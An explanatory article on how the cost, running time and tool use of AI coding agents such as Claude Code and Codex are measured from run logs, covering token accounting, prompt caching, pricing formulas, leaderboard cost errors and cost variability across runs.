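# Measuring the cost, running time and tool use of AI coding agents, and what replay logs add

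## What happens in a coding agent's run, and what can be counted?

A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until a task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as repairing a failing test or adding an option to a program, and the agent works directly on the user's files. A chatbot would give one reply, which the user would have to apply by hand. An agent may call the model dozens of times before it reports back, and each call adds to the cost.

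This makes a task's cost and duration hard to guess from the wording of the request, so researchers, companies that pay for agents and engineers who run the servers behind them measure both, mostly from records that the agents write as they work.

The software around the model is the *harness*, which many papers call the "scaffold". It builds the text that the model receives, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and enforces limits. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the harness and model together. Cost also depends on both, since the harness determines how much text goes into each call.

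### One small run

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a run that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. Before first calling the model, the harness assembles a prompt much longer than that request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex's prompt contains: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder and, finally, the request. The provider's server converts this text into *tokens*, numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. Models take in and produce text as tokens, and providers bill by them. All the text the model receives in one call is its *context*.

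The model's first output is a *tool call*, a request for the harness to do something, in this case to run the project's tests with `npm test`. The harness runs the command, appends the resulting report of three failures to the context and calls the model again. The second output contains two tool calls, one to read auth.ts and one to read its test file, and the harness appends the contents of both. The third contains calls to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, which now pass. The fourth output is a sentence announcing the fix. Because it contains no tool call, the loop ends, and the harness returns the sentence with the token counts and the cost.

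The six-word request led to four model calls and five tool calls, but its wording did not fix those numbers. If the edit had failed the tests, the loop would probably have repeated, and by default Anthropic's software does not limit how many times it can repeat. A vague request such as "improve this codebase" can therefore run for a long time.

### Sessions, requests and steps

To count the parts of a run, we first need to name them. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) released records of about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the daily work of 43 developers, and organised them in three levels. A *session* is the whole conversation, including its accumulated context. Within a session the user makes one or more *requests*, each a task in ordinary language. The agent resolves a request in *steps*, each consisting of one call to the model and the tool calls it produces.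 The auth.ts example is a session with one request and four steps. If the user then asked for another test, that would begin a second request, and its first step would start from everything already in the context. In the TraceLab records, a request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls on average.

Benchmark studies mostly use the term *run* for one attempt by one agent at one task, from the first prompt to the final answer or cut-off. A run is usually a session with a single request. Anthropic's guide to evaluations calls a run a "trial".

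A published number of turns means little unless the reader knows which definition of "turn" the study used. Anthropic's developer documentation defines a turn as one round trip between model and tools, so the auth.ts run has four. The company's glossary defines it as everything from the user's message to the end of the agent's response, however many tool calls that includes, and by that definition the run has one. Bolin uses this wider sense for Codex. The `max_turns` setting in Anthropic's developer kit counts only turns that use tools, so a limit of two would have stopped the example run just before the edit.

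Some harnesses also let the model hand part of a task to a *subagent*, a second agent that works in its own context and returns a summary. Only the summary enters the main conversation, so a tally of that conversation alone will be too low because it leaves out the subagent's model calls. Anthropic counts these calls toward the user's ordinary usage limits, and the spending cap in its developer kit covers them.

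### Why the model receives the whole history again

A language model retains nothing of a conversation between calls. The context at step four must therefore contain everything the model should take into account, including the request and the contents of the files from step two. Each step adds the model's latest output and the tool results, so the context keeps growing.

The total input therefore grows faster than the number of steps. If the first prompt has *s* tokens and every step adds *a* more, then *n* calls take in *n* × *s* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. For example, if the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, four calls take in 52,000 tokens and forty calls take in 1.96 million. The context at the fortieth call is only 88,000 tokens long, so nearly all of the input over the forty calls is text the model had already received at an earlier step.

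Providers avoid most of the repeated work with a *prompt cache*. The server stores the results of processing a prompt. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the server loads those results and processes only what is new. Bolin explains that Codex therefore appends new messages and leaves earlier ones unchanged. For example, if the user moves to another folder mid-conversation, the harness adds a message about the move instead of editing the old one. An early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which kept prompts from matching.

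Bolin writes that when the cache works, computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than with its square. *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of ways to make coding agents cheaper, points out that caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens. Two runs with equal token totals can therefore have quite different bills, so a log is much more useful if it separates cached from uncached input.

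In January 2026, Codex still sent the full history over the network with every call. By April, according to *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026), most Codex traffic had moved to a connection that stays open between calls. The server keeps the earlier items in memory, and Codex sends only the new ones. This saves time, but the model's context at each step is still the whole conversation.

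The context can't grow indefinitely, because every model has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens for one call, counting input and output together. When a conversation gets close to this limit, the harness *compacts* the history, replacing it with a much shorter version, and the context starts to grow again.

### What a run log contains

Claude Code and Codex both save a log of every session by default. Such logs are also called transcripts, traces or trajectories. Zhu and colleagues found the same kinds of entry in both agents' logs: general information such as the model's name, the user's messages, the model's reasoning (encrypted), the text shown to the user, the tool calls with their exact arguments, and the tool results. Every entry has a timestamp, and every model call has its token counts. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language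 Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers report these logs with their studies.

Claude Code and Codex record token counts and tool times differently. Claude Code's field for input tokens leaves out cached text, which has its own fields, while the total in Codex's log includes it. Codex reports how many output tokens went into reasoning, and Claude Code does not. Codex also logs how long each tool took to execute. For Claude Code, Zhu and colleagues had to work this out from the timestamps. They converted both formats to a common one before adding anything up, and a comparison that skips this step can easily be wrong.

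The log often doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a coding agent's final statement that all tests pass doesn't prove that they do, so someone has to test the code the run left behind.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | Who mainly wants it |
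|---|---|---|
| Tokens, by type | Add up the provider's counts over all model calls, keeping uncached input, cached input and output apart | All three groups |
| Dollars | Multiply the token counts by the provider's prices on a given date | Whoever pays; researchers |
| Elapsed time | Subtract the first timestamp from the last | Users; server engineers |
| Steps | Count the model calls, including those of subagents | Researchers; server engineers |
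| Tool calls | Count the tool-call entries, by tool | Researchers; server engineers |
| Outcome | Test the final state of the code | Researchers; whoever pays |

A researcher comparing agents needs to know each run's outcome as well as its cost, because a low cost is of little use if the agent fails, and failed attempts also cost money. For such comparisons, the log should be complete, including every tool call.

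Companies often have far less data. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied the software firm JetBrains for five weeks. An internal gateway there stored the time of each call, the agent, the model, the number of tokens and the credits charged, but nothing about what the call was for. Such data are good enough for budgeting and spotting heavy use. They also show the effect of the repeated history, with the median call sending about 400 times as many tokens as it received. But they cannot separate useful work from waste, and the paper recommends using token spend for resource accounting at most.

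Engineers who run the servers want to know how much of each prompt is new and how long the pauses between steps last. Cached text takes little computation to process, but it takes up storage for as long as the session might resume, including while a slow test suite runs or the user is at lunch. Yu and Nathan, who work on OpenAI's servers, divide the time of an agent loop into work in the company's services, the model's computation, and the time the user's machine spends running tools and preparing the next prompt. They could not have identified which part to speed up from the total elapsed time alone.

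### SWE-bench Verified and HAL

Many of the published cost figures come from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI selected them in 2024, after software engineers had screened a larger set for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests that decide the result. It passes if its changes make the failing tests succeed without breaking others.

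The benchmark has lost much of its value as a measure of ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the full set of 500, but the audit looked only at hard cases, so the 59.4% does not carry over to the full set. Every leading model OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where it publishes its own results. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken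 too.

Research on cost still mostly uses SWE-bench Verified. Bai and colleagues, in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), used it to compare the token consumption of eight models, with four runs per problem. More recent papers also report costs on it, including *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (August 2026) and *SWE-VERIFIER* (October 2026). Using the benchmark to compare costs is easier to defend than using it to rank models by ability, since a cost comparison mainly needs many agents to attempt the same tasks. Its faults probably do affect the costs, though. A model that remembers a fix may need fewer steps to find it, and an agent facing an unfair test can run up high costs on a task it has no real chance of passing. Zhu and colleagues also object that a benchmark task is one isolated request, so replaying it understates how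 much the context grows over a day's work on a real project.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking from Princeton University that lists each agent's dollar cost beside its accuracy. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built it from 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, including a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. The runs cost about $40,000 in total. The team published all the logs, so others can recount the tokens or look for things the team did not. The *HAL* site has since grown to 26,597 runs. The team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, and the top entries are still models from 2025.

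## How are token counts turned into a dollar cost?

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens, so a token total does not determine a bill. Most price lists distinguish four kinds. *Fresh input* is prompt text that the server processes from scratch. A *cache write* is also new text, but the server stores the results of processing it for later calls. A *cache read* is text whose stored results the server only loads. *Output* is everything the model produces, including its *reasoning*, the mostly hidden working-out that comes before the visible answer. Output costs the most because, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* explains, the model has to generate it one token at a time.

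Zhu and colleagues recorded these prices in June 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Fresh input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | 5.00 | 6.25 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | no separate price | 0.50 | 30.00 |

A cache read costs a tenth of the fresh input price for all of these models. OpenAI caches new text automatically and charges the ordinary input price for it. Anthropic's price for a cache write depends on how long the text is stored, and five minutes of storage adds a quarter to the input price. Reusing the text once saves more than this surcharge. For example, sending the same million tokens to Opus twice costs $10 without the cache and $6.75 with it.

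### The formula and the fields it needs

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, a study of how to choose a coding agent on a limited budget, compute the cost of one model call as

C = (I − R − W) × pI + R × pR + W × pW + O × pO

Here I is the total number of input tokens, R is the number of those that the server read from the cache, W is the number it wrote to the cache, and O is the number of output tokens. The four p's are the prices per token of fresh input, cache reads, cache writes and output. The difference in the bracket is the number of fresh input tokens. If a provider has no price for writes, W is zero. The cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its calls, and calls by a subagent that uses a cheaper model need that model's prices.

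The formula works only if I includes the cached tokens. Since Claude Code and Codex count input differently, the same symbol has to come from different fields:

| Symbol | Claude Code log | Codex log |
|---|---|---|
| I | `input_tokens` + `cache_creation_input_tokens` + `cache_read_input_tokens` | `input_tokens_total` |
| R | `cache_read_input_tokens` | `cached_input_tokens` |
| W | `cache_creation_input_tokens` | none |
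| O | `output_tokens` | `output_tokens` |

The output count in both logs already includes reasoning tokens. Codex also lists them in a separate field, so adding that field to the output count would count their cost twice.

### A run of 40 steps

Suppose an agent running on Opus starts with a prompt of 20,000 tokens and takes 40 steps. Each step produces 400 output tokens and 1,600 tokens of tool results, which together make the next prompt 2,000 tokens longer.

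The first call takes in 20,000 tokens and the fortieth takes in 98,000. The agent sends the first prompt 40 times, the text from step 1 39 times, and so on down to the text from step 39, which it sends once. The counts from 39 down to 1 add up to 780, which is the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in the earlier formula for total input. This term makes input grow with the square of the number of steps. Total input is 40 × 20,000 + 780 × 2,000, or 2.36 million tokens, while output is only 16,000.

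| | No cache | Perfect cache | Cache reads also billed as fresh input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $11.80 | $0 | $11.31 |
| Cache writes | $0 | $0.61 | $0.61 |
| Cache reads | $0 | $1.13 | $1.13 |
| Output | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Total | $12.20 | $2.14 | $13.45 |

With a perfect cache, the server processes each piece of input once (a cache write) and loads it from the cache on every later call (a cache read). The writes total 98,000 tokens, which is the length of the last prompt, and the reads total 2,262,000 tokens.

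The last column shows an accounting mistake that charges for cached tokens twice. It starts from an input total that includes cached tokens, then adds the charge for cache reads without subtracting those reads from the total. The result is 6.3 times the true cost. It is also more than the run would have cost with no cache, which is a sign of an error. The opposite mistake is to subtract cached tokens from Claude's `input_tokens`, which already excludes them. For this run, that gives a cost of minus $9.66.

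Caching lowers the price of repeated text, but the total cost still grows faster than the number of steps. Doubling the example run from 40 to 80 steps raises its cost with a perfect cache from $2.14 to $5.78, a factor of 2.7. Bolin's claim that computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation refers to the server's work. The customer still pays for every token read from the cache, and the number of those tokens grows with the square of the number of steps.

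Text therefore costs more the earlier it enters a run. If the agent reads a 1,600-token file at step 1, the file is written to the cache once and read back 38 times, which costs about 4 cents in all. The same file read at step 39 costs 1 cent. The model's output also adds to the cost after it is produced. Tokens that Opus produces at step 1 cost $25 per million as output, plus another $25.25 per million by the end of the run for being written to the cache and read back.

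The example assumes that the server doesn't have the model's output in its cache when the next call arrives. Zhu and colleagues found evidence that this is mostly true of Claude models and GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.4 mostly kept its output in the cache. Keeping the output would save only 9 cents in this example.

Pauses between steps matter more. In the same logs, cache misses began to appear when a pause exceeded five minutes, and after an hour almost every step missed. If the example run has to wait for a slow test suite before step 30 and the cache expires, the server must process and store all 78,000 tokens of that prompt again. That one miss adds 44 cents, about a fifth of the original $2.14. The $2.14 is therefore the lowest possible cost for these token counts, and a real run would probably cost somewhat more.

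### Errors in published costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's dollar costs can be checked against its public logs. Srinivasan and Menzies extracted 58,197 records from 379 of the 380 log archives. Each record covers one agent's attempt at one task, and the records span 11 benchmarks. They converted the providers' token fields to a common form, applied the formula with a single price sheet, and added up the costs for each pass an agent had made through a benchmark. They could compare the total with the published cost for 333 passes.

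The median ratio of published to recomputed cost was 1.00, so the typical leaderboard figure matches the recomputed one. But the 95th percentile was 5.00 and the maximum was 11.7, and errors that large matter a good deal to someone choosing between two agents.

The largest errors came from the cache. In two passes by agents running on Anthropic models, the logged totals were consistent with cached tokens having been counted twice. One pass, through the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, had a published cost of $489.29 but a recomputed cost of $41.76. The other had a published cost of $1,789.67 but a recomputed cost of $180.13. About five hours before one of these passes, the same agent had made another with the same settings. The recomputed costs of those two passes were similar, but the published costs were far apart.

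The mistake in the 40-step example can't fully explain the worst case, a ratio of 11.7. A fresh token costs ten times as much as a cached one, so charging for cached reads a second time at the fresh price can multiply a bill by at most 11. There must be another cause as well, perhaps a second count at full price or an older price sheet.

The other main cause of the cost differences was an old price sheet. For 16 passes with OpenAI's o3 model, the published costs used $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI had since cut these prices to $2 and $8, and Srinivasan and Menzies used the new prices. The token counts agreed, so the published costs were exactly five times the recalculated ones. These 16 passes and the two with double counting would make up 5.4% of the 333, which would explain why the 95th percentile is 5.00.

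For a pass made before the o3 price cut, $10 and $40 may be the prices the team really paid, but figures based on them are a poor guide to what the agent would cost after the cut. Some passes made after the cut also used the old prices, so their figures were wrong when they were calculated.

Srinivasan and Menzies had to infer many of the prices behind their recomputed costs by fitting them to passes that used a single model, and they recovered exact input and output prices for 14 model names. Where a log gave cache use only for a whole pass, they divided it among the tasks in proportion to prompt tokens. This leaves the total unchanged but probably makes short runs look too cheap and long ones too expensive, because longer runs read a larger share of their input from the cache. With a perfect cache, that share is 96% in the 40-step example and 72% in a four-step run with the same prompt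 sizes. Forty-two passes had no usable token records. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore describe their figures as a consistent basis for comparison and don't offer them as reconstructed invoices.

The cost formula for Claude models in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* may contain a similar error. It subtracts cache reads from total input, but not cache writes. If the total includes the writes, each new token is charged twice, once as fresh input and once as a write. In the 40-step example, that would raise the bill from $2.14 to $2.63. The paper reports that its counts of non-cached input and cache writes follow each other closely, and interprets this as a sign that new text goes straight into the cache, but double counting would produce the same pattern.

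The paper's formula prices cached input at one fifth of fresh input, but the list prices it gives for GPT-5 are $1.25 for fresh input and $0.125 for cached input, a ratio of one tenth. At GPT-5's prices, using one fifth raises the cost of the 40-step run from $0.57 to $0.85. Neither problem affects the paper's token counts, but both would inflate its dollar figures if the analysis followed the formulas as printed.

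### Which day's prices?

The maintainers of a leaderboard that collects results for a year have to decide how to handle price changes. If they keep each run's cost at that day's prices, an o3 agent tested after the price cut looks five times cheaper than an identical agent tested before it.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 2,400 test problems for agents that assist with scientific research, calculates all costs from the same fixed price list. Inspect, the framework used to run the tests, logs token use but not dollar amounts. The team's own toolkit, agent-eval, looks up the prices in a saved copy of a list that users of the software library litellm maintain. When the team replaces this copy with a newer one, it recalculates every cost on the leaderboard, so old and new results are compared at the same prices.

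The toolkit counts cache discounts, since many agents are designed to benefit from them. It ignores discounts for slower service, such as batched calls, so agents that use them get no credit for the savings. The order of agents by cost also depends on which copy of the price list the team has frozen. The same o3 agent could cost more than a competitor under a copy made just before the o3 price cut, and less under one made just after. Freezing the prices also doesn't correct bad token counts, so the two double-counted passes on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would be just as wrong.

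The price of a given level of ability is falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In a summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) note that scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with o3 in January 2025, and about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and also cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold and 25-fold for two mathematics benchmarks. The rate evidently depends a lot on the benchmark.

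These figures don't justify dividing a coding agent's cost from last year by 13 to estimate its cost now. Most of the benchmarks in Roodman's report don't test long runs with tools, and the science example compares two different models. A particular model's price may also barely change. In the June 2026 price list, three successive versions of Opus cost the same.

If a log has token counts by type, anyone can apply a new price sheet to it. Applying another model's prices is riskier, because that model might use a different number of tokens. At Haiku's prices the tokens of the 40-step run would cost 43 cents, but Haiku might need 90 steps for the task, or give up after 10. When Bragg and colleagues tested a simple general-purpose agent, two of the models they tried cost 3 to 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet. These models often took more steps or got stuck in loops, and the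 agent could end up twice as expensive with the cheaper model.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

The formula gives the list price of the model calls. Srinivasan and Menzies say their costs exclude hosting, external tools and human review. Hosting means renting or owning the computers on which the agent runs commands and tests. External tools include, for example, a web search service that charges per query.

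Human review is the largest of these costs for many tasks. If a developer who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes reading the agent's patch, that is $10, nearly five times the $2.14 for the example run. A more expensive model could well be cheaper overall if its patches need less checking, but a table of token costs would not show this.

Many users also don't pay list prices. With a monthly subscription, an extra run costs nothing until the subscriber reaches the usage limit, and large customers may have negotiated discounts. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the sessions they collected would cost about $40,400 at list prices. This is a reasonable measure of how much computing the 43 developers used, but a poor guide to what they or their employers were charged. List prices are still better for comparing agents, because everyone can look them up, but a company's budget depends on what it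 is invoiced.

### Reasoning that users pay for but cannot see

Token counts come from the provider, and users have no good way to check the counts for reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show at most a summary or part of the reasoning but charge for all of it at the output price. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a single call with 2,624 reasoning tokens. At $25 per million, those tokens cost 6.6 cents, and the customer never receives the text. In the Codex logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, reasoning made up 41% of the output tokens.

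Providers have reasons to keep the text private, such as preventing competitors from using it to train similar models. But when customers pay by the token for text they can't see, a dishonest provider could overcharge them. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) made an early case for outside audits, and extended it to agent services that make model calls behind the scenes, where customers can't verify the number of calls either.

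Providers can overcharge even for visible text, because the same string can often be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider paid by the token gains from reporting a split with more tokens, and proposes charging by the character instead. Customers could then check the charge for visible text by counting its characters, but they still couldn't count the characters of hidden reasoning.

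Two of the proposed audits try to check hidden reasoning indirectly. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider gives a third-party auditor a kind of fingerprint of the hidden text, which the auditor uses to check the number of tokens and whether the text is relevant to the answer. It detected inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases. *Predictive Auditing* instead estimates how much reasoning the question and answer should have required, and compares this with the bill. Such audits may catch less careful cheats, but Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Token Inflation* that the audits depend on material the provider supplies. They argue that a provider that wants to cheat can prepare this material to pass, and that only evidence outside the provider's control could settle the count.

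*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and Zhu, 2026) describes a system for supplying stronger evidence, called TokenProv, in which the provider issues a signed receipt for each call. The receipt ties the charge to the input the provider accepted, the model it registered and the pricing rule, including any cache discount due. Providers can back the receipts with secure hardware or with proofs produced only when someone requests an audit. With signed receipts, the servers handled between 94.4% and 107.4% of their normal load, and each request took 54 to 66 milliseconds of extra processing, which adds less than three seconds to a 40-step run. The obstacle is that providers would have to adopt the system.

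A provider that counts tokens accurately could still pad answers by making the model wordier than it needs to be. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for padding that uses only the visible answers, and 7 of the 15 commercial services tested behaved as a padding service would. The paper counts any undisclosed intervention that lengthens answers as padding, even one meant to improve them, so a positive result does not establish dishonesty. It also cites audits of commercial gateways (companies that sell access to other firms' models) that found bills off by up to 62.8%.

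For coding agents, the split between cached and fresh input can matter more than the reasoning count. All the output in the 40-step run costs 40 cents, while charging the cache reads at the fresh price would add more than $10. Users can also check this split more easily than the reasoning count. The harness has a copy of every prompt, so it can calculate how much of each prompt repeats the previous one, and the timestamps show whether a pause was long enough for the cache to expire. If the cache count is low after a ten-second pause, it makes sense to check the harness before asking the provider, because a small change near the start of the prompt can cause this.

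## Where do the tokens go, and how much does the bill vary?

The 40-step example used invented numbers. The most complete set of real numbers comes from *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, published in April 2026. Bai and colleagues gave the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified to eight models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2. Each model attempted every problem four times in the same open-source harness, OpenHands, for a total of 16,000 runs.

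An average run used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding question that a model answers in one reply, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. These workloads come from separate datasets with different problems, so the ratios compare typical jobs rather than token use on the same problem.

### Phases and token types

For one model, Sonnet 4.5, the team sorted the steps of every run into five phases:

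| Phase | What the agent does | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Plans, prepares the environment, reproduces the fault | 10.0% |
| Explore | Searches and reads code, looks for the cause | 30.4% |
| Fix | Edits code, debugs, refines the patch | 33.5% |
| Validate | Runs tests and checks for new faults | 16.6% |
| Closeout | Makes final checks, cleans up, writes a summary | 9.5% |

The percentages are shares of steps, not of tokens or dollars. Late steps have more context than early ones, so Validate and Closeout probably account for a larger share of the cost than of the steps. In the 40-step example, the last ten steps are 25% of the steps but 31% of the cost.

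Cache reads were the largest item in every phase, in both dollars and tokens. The paper stresses that this happens even though an output token costs about 80 times as much as a cache-read token. That ratio is for GPT-5; it is 50 for the Claude models in Zhu and colleagues' price list, which makes the result a little less surprising.

The team also followed a single 31-step run on a problem from the astronomy library astropy. The cost of cache reads rose slowly and smoothly throughout the run. Cost spikes came on top of this at the steps that added new text: the opening plan, a test file the agent opened at step 10, a test script it wrote at step 17, test output at steps 23 and 28, and the closing summary.

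### Differences between models

On the same problems, Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per run than GPT-5. The difference seems to come from how each model works, not from some models continuing with harder problems that others had abandoned. Bai and colleagues looked separately at the 230 problems that all eight models solved and the 100 that none solved, and the models ranked in much the same order by token use in both groups.

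Models used more tokens on problems that none of them solved than on solved ones, but the gap varied widely. It was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi K2. The models that used fewer tokens also opened and edited fewer files. For Kimi K2, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder, about half of all file views and edits were of files that the agent had already viewed or edited.

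Every model ran in OpenHands, so the study can't show whether a model uses too many tokens in general or only because it fits this harness badly. The newest models tested are also about a year old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The finding that models of similar ability can differ by more than a million tokens on the same task is likely to stay relevant for longer.

### Twofold on average, thirtyfold at most

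The paper reports that the most expensive of repeated runs of the same task costs about twice as much as the cheapest, but also that such runs can differ by a factor of 30. The two figures look hard to reconcile.

The twofold figure is an average. For each model and problem, the team divided the cost of the most expensive of the four runs by that of the least expensive, then averaged this ratio over the 500 problems, which gave around 2 for every model. The thirtyfold figure is the largest difference between runs of one task in the data. It is a single extreme case among 4,000 combinations of model and problem, so it is little guide to how much runs usually vary.

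Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured the ordinary spread more finely, with fewer tasks and more repetitions. The study ran Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench Verified tasks, each with 12 different descriptions. The model attempted each description 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 2,700 runs. With the description and effort held fixed, the typical spread in cost was a factor of 1.34. This is a geometric standard deviation. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of runs fall between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and the typical cost multiplied by 1.34.

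The bell-curve assumption lets us compare the two studies. With a spread of 1.34, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the observed factor of 2. But the largest gap among 4,000 sets of four runs should be only about fivefold. A thirtyfold gap is far outside that range, so something different probably happened in such cases. For example, an agent may have stopped early in one run and kept repeating the same steps in another.

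In both studies, the cost of expensive tasks also varied more. In Smékal's runs the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost, so a task that costs twice as much has a bill that is about twice as uncertain. If someone tries two agents once each on the same task and one run comes out 20% cheaper, ordinary variation between runs could easily be the reason.

### The task description and the effort setting

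The person who requests the work controls some of the cost. Smékal wrote a full description of each task, including a user story, functional requirements and examples of correct behaviour, and then removed parts of it. Cutting everything except a heading and the user story raised the average cost by 29.7% (90% credible interval 5.1% to 58.7%). The 95% interval just includes zero and there were only five tasks, so the evidence for an average effect is fairly weak. The increase was 13% on one task and 115% on another.

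Removing one section of the prompt at a time made no measurable difference, except for the concrete examples of what the program should return in a given case. Without them, the agent needed about 7% more steps. When reasoning effort was low, the cheapest realistic prompt on four of the five tasks was plain output from the failing tests, with no description. The agent seems to gain most from knowing exactly which cases must pass.

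The effort setting had a much larger effect on cost, which rose from an average of about 12 cents a run at low effort to 56 cents at maximum effort. None of the changes to the description had a clear effect on the success rate, but four of the five tasks were so easy that Kimi K3 solved them in at least 98% of runs. On harder tasks, a vague description might well lower the success rate as well as raise the cost. No description made the cost of repeated runs more predictable.

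### Does a more expensive run succeed more often?

Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on each problem from least to most expensive and compared their success rates. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the introduction, they make the stronger claim that accuracy falls at the highest cost. They found a plateau when they ranked runs by input tokens, and a decline when they ranked them by output tokens.

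The more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, which suggests that much of the extra cost comes from repeated searching that makes no progress. Repetition isn't always wasteful, though, since a developer also reopens a file after a failed test. According to the paper, redundancy does not dominate every expensive run.

A strict spending limit would stop some slow runs that were about to succeed. It would also stop any that were expensive because the agent took a wrong turn early on, which would save money but not make those runs succeed. Measuring the effect of a limit requires imposing one. The four runs can be ranked by cost only after they have all ended, so nobody can choose the second-cheapest in advance. Repeated file views are more useful as a warning sign because a harness can count them during the run.

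Human judgements of difficulty only weakly predict cost. In SWE-bench Verified, experts estimated how long a professional developer would need for each problem. The rank correlation between these estimates and the tokens that agents used was 0.32 on Kendall's scale, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order throughout. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average 15-minute problem. An agent can need to read half the project before making a one-line fix, and it may already have learned in training a fix that would take a person all afternoon.

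### What developers spend in daily use

A benchmark problem starts with an empty history and ends with one patch. TraceLab, the collection of logs by Zhu and colleagues, shows what happens when people keep working in the same conversation. At list prices, its 4,265 sessions, recorded between September 2025 and June 2026, had the following costs:

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
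|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | $9.70 | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 |
| Request | $1.01 | $0.33 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Step | $0.11 | $0.07 | $0.20 | $0.72 |

The mean session cost 16 times as much as the median one because a few very long sessions account for much of the total. The percentiles imply that the cheaper half of the sessions cost at most $1,300, about 3% of the $40,400 total, while the most expensive 1%, some 42 sessions, cost at least $7,500. A budget based on the median cost would have set aside only $2,600 for all 4,265 sessions.

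Much of the difference between sessions comes from their length. The median session had one request, while the longest 1% had 137 or more. A question asked late in a long session also costs more than the same question in a new one because of the accumulated context.

Cache reads made up 59.5% of the total cost, other input 29.2% and output 11.2%. The 40-step example has a similar split, with 53% for cache reads. Only 19% of the "other input" tokens were new. The rest were mostly earlier context that had dropped out of the cache, plus the model's own output coming back as input. If new and old tokens within "other input" had about the same price, roughly 83% of the total bill went on text the servers had already processed or produced.

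Some of the bill comes from caches that expired while a developer was reading, thinking or away from the desk. Without these expiries, the total bill would have been up to 12.8% lower (16.2% for Claude Code and 8.5% for Codex). These are upper limits because they exclude the cost of keeping the text in the cache.

The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now covers a public collection of 665,453 steps, nearly twice as many as in the paper. At July 2026 prices, the mean session cost $11.80 and the median $0.79. Cache reads made up 58.6% of the cost, about the same share as in the paper.

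### When output is half the bill

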